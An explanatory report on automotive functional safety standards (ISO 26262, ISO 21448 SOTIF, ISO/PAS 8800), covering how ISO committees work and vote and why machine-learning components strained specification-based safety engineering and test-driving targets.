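# How functional safety standards bodies adapted to machine learning, and what this suggests for frontier AI standards

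## What is a functional safety standard, and who writes one?

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A functional safety standard sets out how engineers should look for malfunctions that could hurt someone, how much effort they should put into preventing each one, and what evidence they must keep. The standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It was designed for software that programmers write to a specification. Carmakers then began using machine learning, where a component's behaviour comes from training on data, and ISO's automotive committees had to work out how to treat it. European standards bodies have since taken on a similar job for the European Union's AI Act, and rules for the most capable general-purpose models raise the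 same problem.

ISO 26262 counts a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context. A system that meets the standard can therefore still fail and injure people. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), writing for the US road safety regulator NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, explain that the remaining risk is acceptable under industry standards.

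### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, an older and more general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. The IEC published IEC 61508 in 1998 and replaced it with a second edition in 2010. The IEC subcommittee on system aspects of industrial measurement, control and automation produced the standard, so it was first developed with process plants in mind. *History of ISO 26262* (McLellan, 2018) traces the field back to the industrial accidents at Flixborough and Seveso in the 1970s.

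According to the IEC (2010), committees in particular industries can base their own standards on this standard, and engineers can apply it directly where no industry standard exists. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) highlights two of its features. One is the safety lifecycle, a sequence of safety tasks that starts with the first concept of a product and continues after production begins. The other is a probabilistic approach to failure, in which engineers work to targets for how often equipment may fail dangerously.

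The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 covered only passenger cars. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended it to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds (Sini and Violante, 2020, *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*). It also added a part on semiconductors. Both editions deal with malfunctions. A separate standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, covers harm that a car does when nothing has broken, for instance when bright sun overwhelms a camera.

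### One hazard, from analysis to test

Becker and colleagues applied the opening phase of ISO 26262 to a generic braking system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control. They identified nine hazards, including unintended deceleration, such as a car braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear.

The work begins with a hazard analysis, and ISO 26262 lets the analyst choose the technique. Becker and colleagues used one in which the analyst checks whether each command in the system would be dangerous in the wrong situation, or if it came too early, too late, too strongly or for too long. For example, a command to raise the hydraulic pressure at all four wheels is harmless when a collision-avoidance system has requested it, but hazardous when the driver's foot is off the brake and no other system has requested braking. The study found 159 unsafe variants across fifteen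 commands.

Next the team places the hazard in driving situations and rates each combination. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 situations, such as driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic on a good road with sharp bends. There are three ratings:

- Severity is how badly the resulting crash would hurt people, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E1 (very unlikely) to E4 (highly likely).
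- Controllability is how well the people involved could still prevent the harm, from C1 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, a grade from A to D that sets how much rigour developers must apply. Adding the three ratings gives the same results as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets the label QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety measures.

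For the braking example, a team might judge that a crash from behind could kill someone (S3), that cars are very often on busy motorways (E4), and that the driver behind has little chance of stopping in time (C3). The scores add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. A team that thought the driver behind was more likely to stop in time would choose C2 and arrive at ASIL C. The hazard gets the strictest ASIL from any of the situations assessed.

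Because the grade combines three factors, a hazard that could kill may still be graded ASIL A or QM if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope. The grade also depends on the system being analyzed. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves unexpectedly. This hazard may get a lower ASIL in an analysis of the brakes than in an analysis of the steering, because the brake analysts assume that the driver can still steer.

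These ratings depend on judgement. Sini and Violante describe the rating exercise as mainly brainstorming among engineers, with results that depend on who is in the room, and they propose using simulation to make it less subjective. They disabled a simulated emergency braking system without warning the driver, then used the speed difference between the vehicles and the time left before collision to support the ratings. They studied only brakes that fail to act, not brakes that act without cause. Johansson and Sanfridson, two engineers from the vehicle industry, argue that automated driving poses a more basic problem for the ratings because the number of relevant situations may be vast, and because an automated car makes decisions that reduce its own risk, which changes the exposure the analysts are trying to rate. They would instead set limits on how often each class of harm may occur.

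Once the hazard has its ASIL, the team writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle. In this example, the goal could be that the car must not brake hard without a valid request. The engineers then break the goal down into requirements in stages. A functional requirement might be that the brake controller must confirm any request for hard braking against a second, independent signal. A technical requirement would specify the signals and how quickly the controller must detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state. A software requirement would specify the comparison the program must make. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and each of these requirements inherits the goal's. Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals and 198 functional requirements for one conventional braking system, before anyone had designed a particular product.

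Engineers draw the software work as a letter V. The left arm descends from the requirements through the architecture to the design of individual units, and the code sits at the bottom. The right arm ascends through tests of single units, then of units working together, then of the complete software against its safety requirements. Tests of the whole vehicle follow the same logic. For the braking goal, engineers could drive at motorway speed, feed the controller a false signal and check that the car does not slow down.

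The ASIL determines how thorough all this must be. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods for software in the standard, including coding rules, inspections, and ways to derive test cases and detect errors while the program runs. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL. They sum up the underlying principle as an assumption that if developers work with enough rigour, the risk from software failure will fall to an acceptable level. The principle does not depend on measuring how often the software errs, but it does require a complete specification, because engineers check each step down the left arm against the specification from the step before.

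The results go into a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In the form Salay and Czarnecki describe, it lists the hazards and safety goals, traces each goal through its requirements to the software, and attaches the test results. It must also include an argument that the list of hazards is complete enough.

For an automated car, the "stated use" is called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the makers intend the automated driving system to work. A safety case for a system designed for dry motorways in daylight supports no claim about its safety on a snowy village street. Failures inside the domain can still differ in kind. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, from an open-source driving project, treats unintended braking from a software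 bug as a functional safety issue, and a collision in traffic too complex for the system as a SOTIF issue.

### Committees, experts and votes

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, which do the technical work through three levels of committees. Technical committee 22 (TC 22) covers road vehicles. Its subcommittee 32 (SC 32) handles electrical and electronic components, such as cables and fuses, as well as cybersecurity. Working groups under SC 32 draft the texts. WG 8 is responsible for functional safety and WG 14 for "Safety and Artificial Intelligence". SC 32 was created in 2014, after an earlier group had produced the first edition of ISO 26262. Japan runs SC 32's secretariat, and ISO lists 38 participating members, which must vote, and 14 observers.

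A country usually forms its view in a national "mirror" committee, such as Germany's NA 052-00-32 AA (DIN, *ISO/TC 22/SC 32*). The participating countries also appoint experts to the working groups. Under the joint rules of ISO/IEC (2026), these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that appointed them, although most have an employer with an interest in the result. McLellan's account of the second edition relies on one such expert, Kurt Shuler, then head of marketing at the chip-design firm Arteris, who worked on the semiconductor part. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, as the European association of car-parts suppliers has done in SC 32.

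A new International Standard starts with a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a subcommittee as large as SC 32 at least five must also offer experts. The working group writes a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and the text is revised until the chair finds consensus. Every national body in ISO can then vote on the draft over twelve weeks. If the text needs technical changes after that vote, a six-week vote on the final version usually follows.

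Consensus at ISO and IEC does not require unanimity. They define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that has tried to reconcile the arguments. The committee's leaders decide whose opposition is important enough to count. They must try in good faith to resolve that opposition, but they may go ahead if they fail, and the objectors can appeal. A determined minority can slow a text in committee but cannot veto it.

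The formal vote is stricter. An International Standard needs two-thirds of the votes of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If all 38 participating members of SC 32 voted and no other country did, ten negative votes would stop a standard.

The rules also limit how long a project may take. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that a single, stricter timeline would replace several earlier development tracks from 5 October 2026. A project must then reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though an International Standard may get one extension of up to a year. The automotive committees wrote ISO 26262 and its companions under earlier rules.

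### Four kinds of document

A committee that cannot reach the threshold for an International Standard, or cannot wait, can publish another type of document instead. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, and a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is for what ISO calls an urgent market need. Both may contain requirements, but a Technical Report may only provide information, such as a survey of the state of the art.

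| Document | Agreement needed to publish | Votes in favour if all 38 SC 32 members vote | Lifetime under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 29, if no other country votes | Review within five years, then renewable without limit |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of participating members voting | 26 | Review within five years, then renewable without limit |
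| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of participating members voting | 20 | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of participating members voting | 20 | Review within five years, then renewable without limit |

A PAS can therefore be published even if almost half the countries that vote object, so it is quicker to approve but is weaker evidence of agreement. It may not contradict an existing International Standard, but two competing PAS may cover the same subject. ISO's automotive document on machine learning, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), is a PAS. It was published in December 2024, so ISO has until the end of 2030 to convert it into a more durable kind of document or withdraw it.

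All four kinds are voluntary unless a law or a contract invokes them. Becker and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as a voluntary industry standard and note that many of the basic systems in cars on the road predate it. US federal law requires manufacturers to fit electronic stability control to light vehicles from model year 2012 onwards, but that rule covers what a car must have, while ISO 26262 covers how engineers develop it. A carmaker can bind its suppliers to the standard through a purchase contract. European Union law can also treat a product that meets a "harmonised standard" as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

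## Why did machine learning not fit ISO 26262?

ISO 26262 has engineers check each stage of software work against a complete specification. Machine learning does not fit this process because engineers cannot write a complete specification for a task such as recognising pedestrians, and reviewers cannot read a trained neural network as they would read code. Salay and Czarnecki built their 2018 analysis around these two obstacles, going through Part 6, the software part of the standard, requirement by requirement to find out which requirements still worked for machine learning.

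The standards of the time offered developers little guidance on machine learning. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, note that IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence. None of the main changes listed in the hardware part of ISO 26262's second edition (ISO, 2018) concerns machine learning. Machine learning was also only one of several difficulties with automated cars. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, name others, including the absence of a driver who can step in and algorithms that do not behave the same way every time.

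### No complete specification

In 2012, soon after the first edition appeared, Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch raised the specification problem in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. The paper begins with antilock brakes and stability control, which rest on physical models of the car that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full technical specification. A system that brakes for other road users must also interpret its sensor data and predict what people will do next, and it can only do so in time by making assumptions. Some of those assumptions will be false in some situations.

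Even before machine learning, software could meet its specification and still be unsafe. Airbag designers treat a certain acceleration as the sign of a crash. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag went off as specified, and an accident followed. But the designers had written their rule down in advance, so other engineers could study where it might fail. A learned component's rule does not exist until training has finished. Before that, the developers have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving, which cover a very small part of what can happen on a road. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with points taken from a sine wave, which a straight line can fit well while misdescribing the rest of the wave.

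This also weakens the tests. Engineers can show that the learning algorithm and each artificial neuron work as designed, but neither result is evidence that the trained network will brake for the right things.

Salay and Czarnecki, crediting Spanfelner and colleagues, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A rule describing an upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head would fit many pedestrians but miss a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is behind another object. Human categories of this kind seem to depend partly on examples, so no list of rules captures them completely. Developers turned to machine learning for this task because they could not write a complete rule to program.

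A training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input and a training set covers only the examples in it. Those examples may not represent real driving well, and they probably include few dangerous situations, since these are rare on the road. The network may also learn incidental details of the training data, and streets change after training ends.

### No readable workings

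Some learned models are easy to follow. In a weather model built as a Bayesian network, which links named quantities by probabilities, a reviewer can find a node labelled "precipitation type" and judge whether its links make sense. But a neural network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, without labels a person would recognise.

ISO 26262 relies on people reading the software. Its verification methods include walk-throughs and inspections, in which engineers look for mistakes in a design or program. These would be useful even without a specification. Everyone is an expert on pedestrians, as Salay and Czarnecki observe, so a reviewer who could follow how the network detects them would notice if its method was bad.

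Researchers were already working on ways to explain what a network does, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced its answer. Salay and Czarnecki warn against one method, which trains a system to justify its answers as a human would. These justifications may be easy to understand, but they do not describe how the network reached its answer, so they cannot support a safety case. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that developers mainly used explanation techniques to improve their networks rather than to assess safety.

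### How much of Part 6 was still usable

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a learned component. Many assume conventional code. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network. Radlak and colleagues cite the same work for the more favourable finding that developers could use or adapt 70% of the unit-level techniques that the standard highly recommends.

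In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki, working from their longer list of 83 methods, examined the effect of each obstacle separately. They looked at two groups, verification methods and testing methods, and calculated a score for each group at each ASIL:

S(a) = [sum of C(m) × R(m, a)] ÷ [sum of R(m, a)]

Both sums run over all methods m in the group. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method under the condition being examined and 0 if they cannot. R(m, a), the method's weight at ASIL a, is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method and 1 if it only recommends it. S(a) is therefore the weighted share of methods that remain usable.

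Three invented methods show how it works when there is no specification:

| Invented method | Still usable, C(m) | Weight at ASIL B | Weight at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs with the written requirements | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Measure memory use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed in corrupted data and watch the response | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At ASIL B the score is (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. At ASIL D it is (0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5, or 0.60, because the unusable method now carries more weight. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs, which differed very little:

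| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable workings | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but unreadable workings | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Engineers cannot use about half of the verification methods and about half of the tests without a specification. If they cannot understand how a model works internally, they cannot use three-quarters of the verification methods, but they can still use almost all of the tests, because most tests only compare inputs with outputs.

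A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and the table has no row for that combination. Its score in each column could be no higher than the lower figure there, so at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores also leave out the standard's coding guidelines, design rules and fault-tolerance methods.

More importantly, the weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, not how many dangerous errors the method catches. Radlak and colleagues make this objection to the Salay analyses. A score of 0.97 means that engineers can still carry out nearly all the recommended tests on a network they cannot read, but those tests would not necessarily find 97% of the errors they would find in ordinary software.

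It is also hard for a learned component to pass the required tests. At every ASIL, unit tests must show that a unit performs its specified function, so Salay and Czarnecki conclude that engineers must treat each failure on a test set as serious. Programmers can correct every error they find in conventional code, but a learned component normally still gets some test examples wrong after its developers have done everything they can.

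### Why test driving could not settle the matter

An alternative is to accept that a learned component makes errors and measure how often. ISO 26262 already treats hardware this way. A chip can fail at any moment through wear or a stray particle, so the standard limits the failure rate. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the target for ASIL D as 10 "failures in time" (failures per billion hours), or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The target for ASIL B and C allows a rate ten times higher.

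That figure applies only to random hardware failures. Texas Instruments (2020) states that both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 exclude systematic failures, such as design errors, from the calculation. Software does not wear out, and ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to address bugs. It has never set 10⁻⁸ per hour, or any other rate, for the errors of a learned component. Even so, it is easy to apply the number to learned components. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which argues for testing AI on unfamiliar inputs, tabulates ASIL D as roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour beside the levels used in aviation.

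A developer that adopted the hardware target would need about 3/r hours of driving without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a learned component met it, where r is the target failure rate per hour. If the component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours with no failures, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

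To lower that bound to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the developer needs 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night covers 8.76 million hours a year, so the test would last about 34 years. One failure would extend it to about 54 years, because the bound is then roughly 4.7/n.

The same arithmetic appears in a RAND Corporation estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Showing that they were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected along the way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that a Bayesian method, which counts evidence gathered before the road test, can cut the 275 million miles to 69 million. But for a learned component, that earlier evidence has to come from the kind of verification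 that the two obstacles weaken.

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Schildbach notes that, strictly, developers may not change anything during such a test, and a company that retrains its network every few weeks could never finish one. Evidence from one version also doesn't transfer easily to the next. Salay and colleagues explain that retraining can produce a network with a very different internal structure, sometimes even from the same data.

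ISO 26262 has one route, the "proven in use" argument, by which a field record can replace the normal development process. Schildbach gives the limit at ASIL D as one incident in a billion hours, ten times stricter than the hardware target. Demonstrating this with the same fleet and level of confidence would take about 340 years. Lower grades would be easier to show, but Schildbach expects automated driving functions to generally receive high ones, because there may be no driver able to prevent the harm.

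Schildbach thinks the rates in ISO 26262, even 10⁻⁸ per hour, are too high for the public to accept automated cars. These rates are development goals, and finished systems usually achieve much lower rates.

### What engineers proposed instead

Salay and Czarnecki wanted to keep the standard's approach and adapt its requirements. They began with what they called a decision gate, under which engineers should program any safety requirement they can fully specify instead of using machine learning. Engineers can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it using radar or laser sensors with ordinary signal processing. The broader requirement is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

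They proposed partial specifications where learning was necessary. Engineers may be unable to define a pedestrian, but they can state that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that adding snow to a picture must not change whether it contains one. Developers could use such statements to generate extra training images, guide training and reject implausible outputs on the road. But some rules are hard to apply. For example, a program that checks for two arms and two legs must first recognise arms and legs, which nobody can fully specify either.

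The rest of the specification would set requirements for the data. Developers would state in advance what range of situations the training and test sets must cover, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous, and then check the data against that statement. Reviewers could inspect the statement, but it would do little for situations nobody thought to list. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that it is less clear how to deal with those.

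They also suggested surrounding the learned component with other software. In one arrangement, a conventionally programmed obstacle detector makes the safety-critical decisions, and the learned component improves the car's behaviour within the limits set by that detector. In another, the car relies on the learned detector until the detector's confidence drops, then switches to a cautious rule that treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. A third uses several detectors built with different models or training data, and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

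Redundancy could make the amount of testing manageable. Suppose that two detectors each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, and that the car is in danger only if both miss the same one. If their errors are independent, that happens about once in 100 million hours, which matches the ASIL D hardware figure. A developer could test each detector to that level with 30,000 hours of driving, which the fleet of 1,000 cars would complete in 30 hours. But if one detector also fails in just 1% of the cases where the other does, the combined failure rate is a hundred times higher. The benefit therefore depends on independence, which there were reasons to doubt. Schildbach cites experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program and were likely to make the same mistakes. Two networks may likewise both miss a pedestrian in fog, even if they were trained on different data.

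Monitoring has a related weakness. Mohseni and colleagues favour monitors that detect errors while the car is driving, but they point out that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, particularly when conditions differ from those in training. A switch triggered by low confidence would not operate when the network is confidently wrong. Better estimates of uncertainty exist, but they need more computation. One implementation they describe runs the network 128 times to judge a single output, which is a lot for a computer in a moving car.

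Salay and colleagues also recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate parts for engineers to specify and test. Both Salay analyses assume that programmers still design the overall architecture and that machine learning fills in individual components.

Spanfelner and colleagues had instead accepted that some violations of a safety goal were unavoidable, and wanted the industry to agree on a tolerable rate. Their example is a radar that mistakes a drinks can for a car and triggers the emergency brake. Engineers could estimate how often a can lies at the critical distance and angle, and tolerate the flaw if this was rare enough. Independent assessors would examine how the company tested its sensors and algorithms, and the company would keep monitoring for violations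 after the cars went on sale. Estimating how often each cause occurs is easier than measuring total failures per hour, but the result depends on how good the list of causes is.

### Which proposals reached later standards

The 2018 analysis by Salay and Czarnecki no longer describes the current standards. Its proposals on data and monitoring have close counterparts in ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on machine learning, although this does not show that the committee took them from the analysis. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 includes monitoring on the road and checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) adds redundancy and robustness testing to that list. ISO/PAS 8800 also contains something similar to the analysis's partial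 specifications. Developers derive safety requirements partly from a definition of the possible inputs and from properties the system should have, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

The demand for an agreed error rate was less successful. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. It argues that the existing standards do not show how to do this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a driver.

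The committees also put the new rules in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800. Salay and Czarnecki had drafted amendments to ISO 26262 itself, and Radlak and colleagues had argued against a stand-alone standard, saying it would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict existing ones. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers first decide which parts of a system stay under ISO 26262, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models.

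ISO is still revising ISO 26262. In 2024 it reviewed the 2018 edition of Part 6 and confirmed it as the current version. Work on a replacement began in October of that year, according to *ISO/WD 26262-6*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and not appear before 2027. In March 2026 the vocabulary part of that edition was still an ISO working draft.

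## Why did the committee write a separate standard for hazards without faults?

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. But a camera that works as designed may still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, and the car may hit them. WG 8, the ISO working group for functional safety, covered such hazards in a separate standard, ISO 21448. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard without any fault.

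ISO accepts that one could call such gaps systematic faults, ISO 26262's term for design errors and bugs, but says they need different measures. Checking software against its specification can find bugs, but it cannot reveal that the specification left out a condition such as low sun.

### How SOTIF became a separate document

*Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, a trade article from Automotive IQ, gives a more practical reason for the separation. It says SOTIF was originally going to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but the subject was so broad and complex that it delayed the second edition, and SOTIF eventually became a stand-alone draft. The article names no committee member as its source. The second edition came out in December 2018, and the SOTIF document, ISO/PAS 21448, followed on 9 January 2019. Those dates fit the article's account, but they would fit equally well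 if WG 8 had always planned two companion documents.

*Development of the ISO 21448* (Schnellbach and Griessnig, 2019) reports that no international standard addressed the risks of assisted and automated driving as a whole, and that WG 8 had "decided years ago to close this gap". *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reports that Riccardo Mariani, then Intel's chief functional safety technologist, did not think ISO 26262 was enough to guarantee safety. Mariani pointed to "the Uber accident", in which a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. If WG 8 made its decision years before 2019, the accident cannot have prompted it, though it may have made the work more urgent. Neither account establishes whether WG 8 ever planned a Part 14.

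The second edition of ISO 26262 therefore appeared without rules for learned components. It also had little on automated cars. Tech Design Forum reported in 2018 that ISO was leaving that subject to the SOTIF document. But that document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was aimed mainly at emergency braking and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2, on an industry scale that runs from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. From level 3 upwards the system watches the road itself. ISO said developers could consider using the document for these higher levels, but warned that the higher levels might need additional measures.

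ISO also left out established systems such as stability control and airbags, reasoning that engineers already had trusted ways to design and test them. The standard therefore doesn't cover the airbag in the German pothole case.

WG 8 first published the document as a PAS and planned to turn it into a full International Standard within about three years. Chaussis (2021), a safety expert at Renault, reported that the public draft had come out at the start of 2021 and that publication was still due in the first quarter of 2022, despite the pandemic. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) appeared at the end of June, four months late. It had grown from 54 pages to 181 and covered levels 1 to 5. WG 8 had also reworked the definitions and added a clause on monitoring cars after customers start using them.

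### What has to go wrong

Suppose a car has a level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes in town, using a neural network to detect pedestrians in the camera image. One clear morning the car is heading east with the sun just above the road when someone steps onto a crossing. The network does not detect the pedestrian, and the car does not slow down.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency, and this case could involve both. It involves an insufficiency of specification if nobody wrote down what the car should do when the sun blinds its camera. It involves a performance insufficiency if the camera cannot resolve a dark figure against a bright sky, or if the network was trained on too few pictures of this kind. The car has these weaknesses on every trip, but they cause trouble only under what ISO calls a triggering condition, which here is a pedestrian standing in front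 of a low sun.

The driver could still brake, but the same sun is dazzling them. A driver who has come to trust the system might also be looking at a phone, which ISO treats as foreseeable misuse. Developers have to take this misuse into account because it makes the network's error harder to correct, even though it did not cause the error.

### The four groups of scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. This gives four groups:

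| Scenarios | Example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses with the sun behind the car | Keep them safe when the system changes |
| Known, hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun | Improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous | Glare from a wet road hides a pedestrian, and nobody has thought of this | Search for them, then treat each one as known |
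| Unknown, not hazardous | A harmless situation that nobody has considered | Nothing |

At the start of a project, the groups of known and unknown hazardous scenarios may both be too large. Developers shrink the unknown group by finding scenarios, which at first makes the known group larger. They then shrink the known group by changing the car. Before release, they must argue that both groups are small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

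### Working through the low-sun example

The developers first describe the system, including the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. They then identify the hazards much as they would under ISO 26262, and may rate severity, exposure and controllability in the same way. But SOTIF hazards have no ASIL, and the developers use the ratings only to help decide how much testing to do.

Instead of an ASIL, developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target, which is the test result that would show they have met it. They can base these on accident statistics or the record of similar systems already in use. ISO also mentions a French principle under which a new system should be, overall, at least as good as existing ones. A developer may then accept more risk from one hazard if the new system reduces other risks enough to compensate.

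The developers next search for triggering conditions. They might start with the camera and look for conditions it handles badly, such as glare, or start with the road and work out how combinations of factors such as time of day, slope, wet surfaces and people crossing affect the system. The conditions ISO lists include a rising sun ahead of the car, which can impair a camera, and less obvious ones such as a heavy woollen coat, which affects ultrasonic sensors.

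The developers can leave the system unchanged if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and no particular car faces a situation in which it fails systematically. The second condition matters for low sun. The failure might be very rare on average across the fleet, but someone who drives east to work over the same crossing could experience it every clear morning.

If the risk is too high, the developers change the system. They could improve the camera or the network, add a different type of sensor, or limit what the system may do. In one of ISO's examples, reflected afternoon sun blinds the camera, and the car keeps driving with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, the car asks the driver to take over. Handing over to the driver is a weaker remedy in low sun, since the driver can't see well either. The developers add each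 change to the system description and repeat the analysis.

During verification, the developers then test the known hazardous scenarios. They could add artificial glare to recorded images, run the software in simulation and drive a real car towards the sun on a test track. During validation, they look for hazards nobody has listed, using long drives, fleet tests, randomised inputs and simulation. If a test driver finds that glare from a wet road also hides pedestrians, the developers add that scenario to the known group and go back to redesign.

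A final review recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Under the 2019 text, a system can pass even if testing has revealed a behaviour that could cause harm, provided the developers show that the risk is not unreasonable.

### How much testing a known cause saves

Knowing about a triggering condition can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a developer allows one missed pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and the car faces a low sun for one hour in every 1,000. If low sun were the only cause of misses, the system could miss one pedestrian per 10,000 hours of low-sun driving and still meet the criterion. By the 3/r rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours of low-sun driving without a miss, compared with 30 million hours of ordinary driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving for two hours after dawn could finish in 15 clear mornings.

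Low sun has to share the allowance with other causes. If ten triggering conditions each got a tenth of it, the low-sun test would need 300,000 hours. Testing for specific conditions saves time only if developers know which conditions to look for. For unknown hazards, they still have to rely on general driving, which has the same problem of scale that made road testing impractical for learned components.

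ISO lets developers shorten these drives by using evidence from earlier vehicle programmes, choosing demanding routes, or taking into account how well drivers can control a failure. It doesn't specify when they can stop searching. Developers should reduce the unknown hazardous group "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", but two companies could reasonably disagree about how much effort that is.

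An example in an annex shows how developers rely on judgement even for known hazards. An emergency brake's radar can mistake manhole covers, tunnels or drinks cans for obstacles. The developers limit how hard or how long the car brakes, so that a mistake does less damage to anyone driving behind. Testing then shows that they have dealt with every known cause except a moving can. They accept that one on the "assumption" that a moving can in front of the car is very improbable. The annex doesn't estimate how rare such a can is, although Spanfelner and colleagues, who had used the same example, wanted engineers to do so.

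### Two pages on machine learning

ISO mentioned machine learning in the introduction to the 2019 document as an example of a function that may fail to understand a situation correctly. Its guidance on machine learning takes up less than two pages, in an annex on "off-line training", meaning training done before the network goes into the car.

In the process the annex describes, developers collect data from test tracks, simulation and public roads, and people label what the network should learn to recognise. The developers check the labels, train the network and test it on the training data. They then test it again on separately collected and labelled data, because the network may have learned coincidences in the first set. If most of the training pictures of pedestrians came from cloudy days, for example, a second set with the same bias would not reveal that the network performs poorly in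 low sun. ISO therefore also recommends checking each step of the training process for sources of bias, including the choice of routes, drivers and driving conditions.

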